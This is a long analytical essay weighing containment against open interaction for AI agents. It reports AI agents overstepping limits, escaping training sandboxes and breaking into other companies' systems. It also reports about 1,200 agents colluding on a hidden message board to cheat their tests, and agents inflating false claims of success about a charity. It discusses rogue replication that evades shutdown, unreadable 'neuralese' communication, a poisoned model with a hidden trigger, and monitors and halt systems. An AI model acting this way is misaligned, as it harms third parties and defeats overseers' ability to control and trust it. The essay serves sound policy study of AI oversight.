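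OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October, and permanently stopped training the model involved. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It describes a full "safety case", the kind of structured argument that aviation and nuclear power rely on, as an aspiration.

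On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had ended live internet access during frontier training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that models now work with a stored copy of the web. Training loses something as a result, because a stored copy is less varied than the internet and can't respond as live websites do. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for a company to find such weaknesses itself than to hear of them from a victim, but these tests can't show how many remain.

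OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping its models, which the company had built by November. The system connects to every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output should also stop if the system fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the step that failed in September.

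The 35 seconds begin only when somebody, or an automatic rule, decides to act. If an employee had made that decision on acknowledging the September alert, the system would have stopped the agent about 16 minutes after its first successful question, instead of more than two and a half hours after it. A faster halt would have made little difference in July, when the company took at least a week to realise that it had anything to stop.

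Developers disagreed about pausing. The Next Web reports that shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Outsiders cannot easily check whether those safeguards hold, and Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during tests.

### Leaks as an argument for openness

A closed environment that sometimes fails still contains agents the rest of the time. Even if OpenAI can't reliably keep its agents in, it doesn't follow that closed environments achieve nothing or that letting agents meet openly would be no worse.

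Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory runs AI agents for a year in a closed environment that fails once, and that staff take a week to notice. Even if every agent gets out, they have outside access for one week in 52, about 2% of what they would have had in an open deployment. For the closed environment to be useless, each hour of access during the leak would have to do 52 times as much harm as an hour of ordinary open access.

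An hour of leaked access is probably worse than an hour of intended access, because outsiders have no warning and the owner isn't looking for harm outside. A developer that trusts a closed environment may also take bigger risks inside it, which can cancel much of its benefit. OpenAI was willing to have large numbers of agents practise hacking because it believed they were isolated. Nobody would knowingly give the same task to so many agents with internet access. Models in development may also not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI.

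The inference is therefore a good reason to distrust a developer whose only defense of a risky experiment is its isolation. It gives very little support to openness, since ending the isolation would let the same agents out for the whole year. A stronger case for openness has to show that ordinary agents do less harm in the open than laboratory agents do, or that the benefits of their contact with one another outweigh the harm.

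### Leaks as an argument for stronger walls

The opposite conclusion, that leaks are a reason to strengthen containment, is more convincing when a laboratory is testing hacking skills. Its agents are good at finding flaws, their safety is still uncertain, and its mistakes harm other companies. Much of what the agents need can be provided inside the closed environment, as OpenAI's stored copy of the web suggests.

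But the same evidence also supports spending on other safeguards. In September, monitoring detected the barrier's failure within minutes, but the agent kept its access because nobody stopped the run. In July, the agents had days to act because nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening. Faster detection and a reliable way to halt runs would have limited the damage in both cases, even without stronger barriers.

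Containment also doesn't correct an agent's behaviour. The agent that set up the message board did so after deciding that it couldn't pass its test honestly. In a more secure environment, it might still have cheated, and OpenAI's test result would have been just as unreliable. For this reason, OpenAI now tries to train models more heavily against exploiting weaknesses in their tests, and the 2017 guidelines treat containment as a temporary tool.

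The case for stricter isolation of laboratory tests does not automatically extend to released agents. Most of the July activity came from an unreleased model that investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%. Ines's assistant hasn't been told to find security flaws, and blocking its access to other people's systems would also stop it from booking her table. The July incident is a warning about what groups of capable agents can do when a task rewards cheating. Owners of ordinary agents should take it seriously, but it can't show how often their agents would behave this way.

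### After an incident, with and without an owner

OpenAI's control over its agents was incomplete, but it had many options once it realised the agents were its own. If agents belonging to thousands of unknown people had carried out the same attack, most of those options would not have existed.

| Task after an attack | With OpenAI as the owner | With many unknown owners |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whose agents they are | Took at least a week | Victims would have to trace each owner separately |
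| Stop the agents | OpenAI could stop the models on its own research computers | Each owner would have to act; a company that supplies the model could cut off its own customers |
| Reconstruct events | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Owners would hold separate logs, if they had kept any |
| Prevent a repeat | OpenAI changed the rules for its research and abandoned one model | Nobody could change every agent |
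| Hold somebody responsible | California has sued OpenAI, and European officials have asked it questions | Victims and governments would first have to find the owners |

A thorough inquiry needs even more from an owner. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Only someone who holds the model and its training data can allow this. If the agents ran on thousands of private laptops, investigators could study the messages on a public forum, but they would usually have no way to learn why an agent had acted on them.

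Having one owner also creates a problem, because that owner controls the evidence. OpenAI defined which week counted as the incident, and the investigators could pursue only questions they and the company had agreed on. Hugging Face's records were an important check because they didn't depend on OpenAI. A victim would have such records even if the attackers had no identifiable owner.

OpenAI could stop its agents from doing anything new by halting the model because it both owned the model and ran it on its own machines. A developer could not do the same to agents running on a copy of a model that anyone can download. Even for a commercial model, Stan notes that experts doubt a single switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

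An agent's owner can be identifiable even if the agent isn't kept in a closed environment. If Ines's agent carried reliable proof that it was acting for her, the restaurant could hold her to a booking or complain about a false one, and an investigator would know whose laptop to ask about. The proof still wouldn't let the restaurant switch her agent off.

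## The argument for keeping agents contained

Knowing whose agent did something helps after the harm is done. The case for containment concerns harms that somebody has to stop while they are happening, and it has four premises:

1. Some harms arise only when agents interact, so tests of single agents miss them.
2. Stopping these harms requires someone who can see and halt every agent involved.
3. Open environments have no such party.
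4. Some of the harms cannot be undone.

The conclusion is that open interaction and self-modification should wait. Many researchers whose work supports the premises do not draw this conclusion. Reid and colleagues, for example, make no policy recommendations.

### Failures that no single agent causes

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though they will soon interact with one another. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, such as when Ines's agent and her friend's agent each book a table for the same dinner. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, such as when two diners' agents bid for the last table until the deposit exceeds the price of the meal. In collusion, agents cooperate where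 people want them to compete, such as when two restaurants' agents agree to keep deposits high. Every agent in these examples may be doing what its owner asked, so testing whether each one follows instructions could miss these failures.

They also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to a failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something the other needs, and hides it or bluffs |
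| Network effects | A small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Owners keep the agents that get results, including those that get them by bullying |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another until their behaviour runs out of control |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help both sides |
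| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with abilities or goals that none of them has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents, for example by using one agent to reach others |

Hammond and colleagues did not estimate how often any of this happens, and groups of advanced agents were still rare when they compiled the taxonomy.

In an experiment led by Anthropic, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, reporting the results in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Some teams acted as a consultancy and others as a software company. The teams were better than single agents at meeting their business goals, but worse at following the ethical rules that developers train models to follow. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped ethical limits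 that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and people found the same gap when they judged a sample without knowing which system had produced it.

This supports the first premise well, because testing the agents one at a time would have missed the problem. But the researchers found it by testing whole teams, which any company that owns all its agents can do before launch. A company whose agent will interact with unfamiliar agents can't assemble the team in advance. According to Reid and colleagues, it can only simulate plausible ones, and the value of the test depends on how well the company guessed what the real ones would be like.

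Better tests of individual agents might also help. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how agents respond to mistakes in the messages they receive, and used this to predict how errors would affect the final answer in six kinds of workflow. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. So the effects of interaction are partly predictable from how individual agents behave. But the prediction also requires knowing how the agents are connected, which nobody knows in advance on the open internet.

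A more basic objection is that many failures blamed on interaction are ordinary security faults. Moltbook exposed private messages because its database was open to anyone, and an OpenClaw agent obeyed an impostor because it trusted a display name. Competent engineers could fix both without restricting contact between agents. The objection is correct, and it removes many of the most alarming anecdotes from the case for containment. But better security would not have changed the results for the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, which no one had attacked, or for Anthropic's market game, where agents matched prices by reading a public listings board.

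### Abilities spread across a group

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents could have an ability that none of its members has. They call the extreme case "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents can do everything a person can, although no agent in it could do so alone.

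Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results. A network that could do this for enough kinds of work would be generally intelligent, and there might be no clear moment when it became so. Its abilities could grow slowly, or jump when somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks. The network could also hire people for narrow jobs it couldn't do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

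This is a projection about a future network, and experiments so far show that adding agents doesn't reliably add ability. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with equal computing budgets. Groups of agents did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning that divides into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. Combined ability is therefore a more immediate concern for tasks that divide easily. Anthropic's group of 45 agents showed that searching software for security flaws is one such task.

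Tomašev and colleagues also give a reason to prefer many agents to one powerful model, which is that people can inspect and slow down exchanges between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. But they assume a market with gateways, identity checks and an authority that can intervene. In an open environment, agents may interact without any of these safeguards.

### The flash crash as an analogy

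An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for trouble between AI agents. US share prices collapsed that day and partly recovered within minutes. According to the essay, the crash lasted 15 minutes and cost about $1 trillion, and escalating interactions between high-speed trading programs caused part of the fall.

Programs with no faults can cause a crash together, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the danger. As a simplified example, suppose a program sells shares whenever the price has fallen by 1%, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.2%. Tested alone, the program sells once and stops, because 0.2% isn't enough to trigger another sale. If ten such programs trade in the same market, a 1% fall triggers ten sales, which lower the price by 2% and trigger all ten programs again.

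The analogy supports the first premise but fits the others less well. An exchange can identify the firms that trade on it and suspend trading, unlike an open environment. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in trading of a major futures contract helped end the fall. The crash is also a poor example of irreversible harm, because most of the $1 trillion loss in share value was temporary, although investors who sold at the bottom did lose money. The programs followed fixed trading rules and acted much faster than today's agents can write messages. An agent might notice that a price makes no sense and stop, or it might talk others into selling.

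Regulators also kept trading programs in the market after the flash crash, adding more safeguards rather than banning them. The crash is therefore good evidence that someone needs the power to interrupt interaction between agents, but weaker evidence for delaying it.

### Who would have to step in?

Reid and colleagues explain why a company that reads everything its agents write may still miss a harm that also involves agents at many other companies. Each company's records look normal on their own, and only someone who combines them would notice the problem.

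Having one party with an overview check agents' work seems to help. When Kim and colleagues had agents work separately and combined their results unchecked, errors in the agents' working steps grew by a factor of 17.2. When a coordinating agent checked the work first, the factor was 4.4. These figures describe errors in the working steps, not wrong final answers. The comparison also provides little evidence about conversations between strangers, because the agents that worked separately did not talk to one another.

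The second premise requires not only checking but also a single party that can halt everyone. E-mail is a counterexample. No authority governs it, yet providers filter messages, share lists of servers that send spam and cut off customers who abuse the service. Financial markets also have many exchanges and regulators, none of which controls everything. Defenders of the premise need to explain why agents should need a single overseer when e-mail and markets don't.

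They probably don't, and the second premise is too strong. It is enough if several parties can together halt enough of the agents in time. E-mail works tolerably without a central authority partly because recipients can protect themselves and a spam message that gets through usually does little damage. Ines can similarly protect her agent by refusing messages from strangers. But when sellers' agents fix a price, the customer who pays it took no part in their conversation, so she has no messages to refuse. Markets protect such customers through authorities that know who the traders are and can punish them.

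The third premise is still true of this weaker requirement, at least for now. Reid and colleagues list the pieces that already exist elsewhere, including trading halts, ways to withdraw faulty software from public registries, and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. No one has assembled them for agents across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that stopped other people's agents would be legally protected.

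Oversight of agents could develop without a world authority. Let's Encrypt issues certificates that let a browser check which website it has reached, and websites adopted it almost universally because it was free and automatic. Reid and colleagues cite it as a model for agent identity, but no equivalent issuer exists for agents, and no one has both the standing and the money to create one. The lack of oversight is therefore a reason to build it, and it justifies keeping agents contained in the meantime only if someone is doing that work.

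### Agents without an owner

Reid and colleagues use "rogue replication" to describe one or a few agents that can copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The copies would keep running after the original task had ended, with no one authorising or supervising them. The organisation that first deployed the agent might believe it had shut everything down.

To do this, Ines's agent would first have to copy its instructions and notes, which would be easy because they are a folder of text files. It would then need a model and another computer, which it could rent with her bank card or break into. A commercial model would require a working account, which the supplier could close. A downloadable model would avoid this, but the more capable ones need expensive hardware, which somebody would have to pay for or the agent would have to use unnoticed. The agent would have to do all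 this without Ines, the supplier or the company that owned the computer stopping it.

Model suppliers, hosting companies and payment services can therefore act against many agents that have no functioning owner. This weakens the third premise, but much less for agents that run downloaded models on hacked computers.

The internet has survived decades of computer worms that copy themselves from machine to machine. A traditional worm behaves in much the same way wherever it goes, so defenders who analyse one copy can recognise the rest. Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions could differ from copy to copy and so be harder to recognise, which is the best reason to treat self-modification and replication together.

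A self-sustaining population of this kind is a projection. Reid and colleagues include it in a discussion of what could happen in open environments, and they say the discussion is not a forecast. Researchers have observed some behaviors that could contribute to one, such as the OpenClaw agent that started background programs with no end point and the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems. In both cases, an identifiable owner could still switch the agents off.

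Even an agent that never copies itself can end up running unsupervised. An owner can set one up on a rented server and forget about it, and it will keep answering strangers as long as the payments go through. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on spending, computing power and the number of copies. A spending limit would also eventually stop a forgotten agent without anyone having to find its owner.

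### Messages that people cannot read

Anyone who could halt every agent would still need to know when to do so. In his post *AI safety can't wait*, published on 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for urgent safety measures. He warned that new models increasingly reason internally instead of writing out their steps, which makes their inferences "difficult to monitor" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*). Smith also warned that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human guidance.

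"Neuralese" means reasoning or communication in numbers instead of words. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers and turns the result back into words at the end. Two agents can skip that last step if one passes its numbers straight to the other. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper, found that agents doing this used 59.4% to 87.9% fewer tokens than agents that wrote to each other. Scribner reports that agents communicating without words have also finished tasks four times faster in experiments. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, even though it leaves overseers without a transcript to read.

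Scribner notes that Smith did not identify any agents that communicate this way or say how common it is. The method inserts one model's numbers into another model's internal layers. Ines's agent and the restaurant's agent can't do that if each runs on a rented model that accepts only ordinary inputs such as text. Neuralese is easier to introduce inside a walled garden, where one company controls both models, so keeping agents in closed deployments would not prevent it. A rule against neuralese would prevent it if developers followed the rule, and Scribner reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models includes such a rule.

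Agents on the open internet are more likely than contained agents to start writing messages that are still in words but hard for people to understand, which Reid and colleagues call "legibility collapse". The agents might gradually adopt abbreviations and shared habits because these save time, without intending to avoid oversight, and nobody would be responsible for keeping the messages readable.

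Researchers have already observed an early form of this. Baronchelli's *Neuralese in plain English* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents began to call the objects "red" or "green", although they had no information about colour. By the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. An outsider could read the word "red" but would not know which object it meant without having followed the group.

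The same thing happens with invented terms. In one simulated town, agents used "clean null" for a claim that they had properly tested and found to have no effect, and an agent then built the term into a grading tool. During OpenAI's July incident, agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block one another's actions on shared infrastructure. Baronchelli and his co-researchers tracked new names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, and found that most never spread beyond where they began.

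The press sometimes reports findings like these as secret languages. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) disputes one such story, about simulated towns run by the company Emergence. Agents there used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times as a reminder that the town recorded their actions. The phrase puzzled outsiders, but its meaning became clear in context.

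That supports a modest version of the worry about legibility. Baronchelli advises reading agents' words alongside their actions, which an owner with complete records can do. In an open environment, one company may have the messages while another has the record of what the agents did next, so an overseer could read every message on a public forum and still misunderstand the agents' plan.

### Harm that outlasts the agents

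The fourth premise is the easiest to accept in its weak form. If Ines's agent sends her medical records to a stranger's agent, she can delete the conversation but not the stranger's copy. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". The term also covers purchases that a seller has already acted on.

Some harms can persist in the models themselves. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers contaminated a small part of the data used to train an agent. When given a hidden trigger, the resulting model leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time, and later training didn't remove the flaw. Any agent built on that model would have the same flaw.

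But people also leak secrets and sign bad contracts, and society lets them talk to each other even though it can't reverse every mistake. It relies on compensation, insurance and punishment instead. These work less well for agents when nobody can identify the owner, or when the damage is far greater than the owner could pay. The fourth premise therefore justifies waiting only where the potential harm is severe. For example, a lost restaurant deposit can't in practice be recovered if the restaurant closes, but that is no reason to keep millions of agents apart.

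### Do large numbers make secret collusion certain?

Some people who discussed Moltbook online argued that agents were almost certainly colluding in dangerous ways already, because even a very unlikely event should occur somewhere among millions of agents with a way to talk privately. If that were true, containment would be more urgent.

The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance that any one agent colludes during some period, and N the number of agents. The chance that a particular agent does not collude is 1 − p. If the agents are independent, the chance that none of them colludes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

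1 − (1 − p)^N

The result depends heavily on what counts as a separate agent. If p is one in a million and N is 1.5 million, the population Moltbook claimed early on, the result is 78%. But only about 17,000 people owned those agents, and if each person's agents behave as a single unit, the result falls to 1.7%. Counting only the roughly 185,000 accounts that had ever posted or commented gives 17%.

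The probability of at least one case depends as much on p, the chance for each agent, as on the number of agents, and nobody has measured p. With 1.5 million agents, a p of one in ten million gives a 14% chance of at least one case, while a p of one in 100,000 makes at least one practically certain. The formula's result looks precise, but it is no more reliable than the guess at p.

Collusion also requires at least two agents. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to collude, the chance that at least two are willing is 44% among 1.5 million agents and about 1 in 7,000 among 17,000. The willing agents would then have to find each other on a site where most posts received no comments.

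The larger problem is that agents running on the same model do not make independent errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses similar reasoning to limit how much more often a team of agents can fail than a single agent, and it explicitly assumes that the agents' errors are independent. In an extreme case, all 1.5 million agents share one model, which has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy collude. The chance of any collusion is then one in a million, however many copies are running, but if the flaw exists, all 1.5 million agents collude.

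Sharing a model doesn't change the expected number of colluding agents, which is 1.5 in both cases. Collusion goes from likely to very unlikely, but it would involve all the agents instead of one or two. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because owners give copies of the same model different instructions and memories. Copies act more alike when they share instructions or read the same popular post.

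OpenAI's July incident shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. If each had joined independently, with a one-in-a-million chance, a group that size would have been practically impossible. But the agents had similar tasks, ran on only a few underlying models, and could read one another's proposals, so each agent that joined made it easier for others to follow. A better estimate of the risk would be based on the conditions that lead many agents to collude rather than on the number of registered accounts.

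### What should wait, and for how long

The evidence is strongest for harms that owners could reduce without cutting agents off from one another.

| Harm | Observed so far | Still projected | A narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that behave worse than single agents | In tests where one company ran the whole team | The same effect among strangers' agents | Test groups as well as single agents |
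| Collusion | In a pricing game and in OpenAI's July incident | Lasting collusion among many owners' agents | Monitor prices and shared message boards |
| Combined ability | On tasks that divide easily | General intelligence spread across a network | Watch what groups can do together |
| Replication without an owner | Some of the ingredients | A population that sustains itself | Limit spending, computing power and copies |
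| Unreadable communication | Number-passing in experiments, and local meanings for ordinary words | Widespread use by agents of different owners | Require readable messages and keep records of actions |

The harms that would best justify a general wait are mostly in the third column. They should still be taken seriously, because a self-sustaining population of agents would be hard to remove once it existed, and waiting for proof would mean waiting until it was too late. But the case for containment then rests partly on a judgement about how much to give up to avoid a severe harm of unknown probability.

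People can share this worry without concluding that agents should be kept contained. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper published alongside Smith's post, recommends that every agent have an identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. It also recommends an external brake for high-consequence systems, and limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the risk grows. These recommendations address the second and third premises by supplying the missing control and basing restrictions on what an agent can do.

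Those who demand a wait also need to specify what would end it. If nobody builds a way to identify agents and stop them across platforms, the wait becomes a permanent ban for owners who comply, while less careful owners continue. The argument is most convincing for agents that can cause severe harm quickly, such as those that can break into computer systems, and much weaker for agents that can do little more than book a table. Owners of the more dangerous agents could keep them contained until somebody has shown that those agents can be stopped across the systems they can reach.

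All four premises concern interaction, so the conclusion about self-modification needs a further step. An agent that edits its own notes and never deals with outsiders can still become less safe, but its owner can see this and stop it. The containment argument applies once the agent also interacts with other agents, because a change can then spread between them and any test of how they behave together soon goes out of date. Ines's agent could save her preference for late dinners without raising these concerns. A note copied from the restaurant agent's message could raise them, so her software could hold it back until she approves it.

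## The argument for letting agents meet in the open

Keeping agents apart until somebody can stop them across platforms would also prevent a lot of ordinary business. People who favour openness have four reasons not to wait: agents need to deal with strangers to be useful, closed platforms give their owners too much power, early contact reveals problems while agents are still limited, and confinement might wrong the agents. These reasons rest on different evidence, and someone can accept one without the others.

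### Doing business with strangers

The argument from usefulness is that people's plans depend on other people and businesses that nobody can list in advance, and an agent that can't reach their agents can do only part of its job.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a holiday booking. Two people want the same accommodation on the same date. One cares most about proximity to the beach, the other about public transport. Each has an agent with access to its owner's preferences and other pending requests, and a third agent handles the accommodation. The two travellers' agents can bid for it, or one can give way in return for payment in a currency used between agents. The agent that gives way can then spend the payment on a request that matters more to its owner.

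Suppose Ines's agent is holding the last room in a seaside hotel. She values the room at $120 more than her next choice, and a stranger, Omar, values it at $200 more than his. If Omar's agent pays hers $150 in credits to release the room, Ines is $30 better off and Omar is $50 better off than if their agents had never talked. Neither owner knew the other existed, so no one could have put their agents into one company's system beforehand.

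But strangers can abuse this kind of deal. An agent could reserve rooms its owner doesn't want and charge other people to release them, and Omar's agent would have no way to tell. The gains may also be very uneven. Any price between $120 and $200 leaves both owners better off, so a much better negotiator could take nearly all of the $80 gain. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect owners to respond by having agents bargain more and faster, which they call "high-frequency negotiation", and warn that this could widen inequality.

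An environment with shared rules would deal with much of this. A booking service that both agents had joined could check that each worked for a real traveller, charge a deposit for holding a room, and expel agents that hoarded rooms. Tomašev and colleagues want agent markets to have guardrails, so their remark that a fully sealed market would be useless is not an argument against common rules.

A shared-rules environment helps only those who join. The holiday deal works only if Ines, Omar and the hotel are all members. If 60% of travellers and hotels have joined, each independently of the others, the chance that all three are members is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. At 90% membership, it is about 73%. Real membership would not be independent, since people who often trade with one another tend to use the same services, but a small scheme would still miss many useful deals.

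The case for open contact is therefore strongest while such schemes are small, and for businesses that will never join one, such as a guesthouse that takes bookings by email. It is weaker when there are only a few parties and they know one another. Tomašev and colleagues also imagine research agents paying for access to other organisations' data and instruments, but a few laboratories could arrange that by contract.

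### Who decides which agents may deal

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "unscripted" from "unrestricted" interaction. Interaction is unscripted when agents can handle requests nobody programmed in advance, and unrestricted when they can deal with anyone. Better technology makes interaction unscripted, but whether it is unrestricted depends on market structure and governance. If agents may meet only on company platforms, the companies decide who deals with whom, and their interests can conflict with their users'.

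For example, Amazon launched AI agents of its own in 2025, and that November it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Comet runs on the user's own computer, and that when the user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to send the short piece of text that would have let Amazon detect an active agent and block it.

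Amazon relied on federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, which apply to a person who gains access to a computer without permission. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and issued an injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then threw it out on 4 August. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. They added that Amazon's reading of the laws could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

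The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, or might count as gaining access itself if it had more control over the assistant. They also did not decide whose authorisation an agent needs, a question on which Pattison and colleagues had seen a standard forming in the platforms' favour. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

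Amazon first asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to its terms of service. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) points out that both moves rely on contract law. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). So a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon probably isn't helping anyone hack it, but Amazon can still block the agent.

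Amazon has reasons besides protecting its position. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that the company cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a fair point, since a shop that has to serve every agent also has to deal with the agents' mistakes.

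The evidence of danger in the Perplexity case was thin, however. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Another of Amazon's complaints, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, is about sales as much as safety. Retail Brew's *Amazon CEO says shoppers will choose retailers over third-party AI platforms* (2026) quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, predicting that many customers will prefer a retailer's own agent. They may, but nobody can find out if retailers block the alternatives. Jassy had earlier been more conciliatory, saying that Amazon expected to partner with outside agents over time (Modern Retail, 2025).

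A stronger objection is that openness might move power to other large companies instead of spreading it. Meta, one of the challengers, is already large. If most shoppers used one of three or four assistants to reach every shop, the companies behind those assistants would decide which sellers the shoppers saw. Supporters of openness can reply that users could at least switch assistants, especially if they can take their data with them, as OpenClaw owners can.

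The dispute also complicates proposals to make agents identify themselves. Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, which gives the agent's developer a reason to hide it. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if large platforms were also barred from refusing them without a genuine security reason.

None of this requires an environment without rules. Perplexity's assistant reads a shop's web pages for a customer who has an account there, without having to talk to unknown agents. A shared marketplace that any qualified agent could join on equal terms would satisfy the argument about power, as long as no competitor controlled admission.

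### What researchers learn when agents mix

Even advocates of containment accept that tests of single agents miss some problems. If they are right, waiting has another drawback, because developers may not discover those problems until agents are more capable and the damage is greater. Two projects give an idea of what there is to learn. Kozobarich followed the AI Village as an outside observer and wrote about it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes Emergence World, the simulated towns that the company Emergence AI built.

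| | AI Village | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 at first, later 27 | 10 in each of five towns |
| Models | Several companies' models together | One model in each of four towns, all four models in the fifth |
| Duration | More than a year, most recently eight hours a day | Two weeks |
| What agents do | Pursue a goal for one to three weeks, sometimes of their own choosing | Live in a town with roles, money, meetings and government |
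| Contact with the outside | Real email, websites and people | Access to information, but events happen in the simulation |

Order broke down in all but one of Emergence's towns. In one of the towns where it did, agents set fire to the virtual police station and the whole population died out. Emergence's researchers found that behaviour spread from agent to agent. An agent that received a hug tended to hug others within an hour, and crime spread in the same way. Agents running on Claude stayed honest in a town of their own but behaved differently in a town shared with other models. The comparison is useful because the single-model towns were otherwise identical, but it rests on only one mixed town. If behaviour spreads so easily, a chance event on the first day might have changed the result.

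The AI Village has no such comparisons, but its agents deal with real people and organizations. In one project, they built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved that conclusion to memory. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

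Kozobarich explains how memory contributes to errors like this. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save, and it later shortens the file if it gets too long. The agent tends to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them, and other agents then read the conclusions and build on them. On another occasion, agents imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it had never existed, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting.

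Real outsiders create situations that designers don't anticipate, and simulations can't replace that. A simulation could have tested the agents' response to a rejection letter, and repeated the test a hundred times with different wording, but only if somebody had thought of it first. Simulations are better for finding out why something happened, because researchers can change one thing and run the simulation again.

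The AI Village's lesson also had a downside, since real people received the false claims about Heifer. And the project is only partly open. Its organisers run all the agents, restrict them from contacting people uninvited, and can read what they write and do. On Moltbook, which was much more open, researchers could not reliably tell which posts agents had written on their own. So far, people have learned more from agents that meet the outside world under one organisation's supervision than from unsupervised agents.

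Some of these lessons may also soon be out of date. In a game the AI Village's agents played, some were secretly assigned to sabotage the group's code, and several of these announced themselves in the chat. Such incompetence is little reassurance about later models. Kozobarich expects better models to fix many basic errors but thinks problems of group memory and false consensus will remain. If that is right, studying groups now is worthwhile even though the models in them will soon be obsolete.

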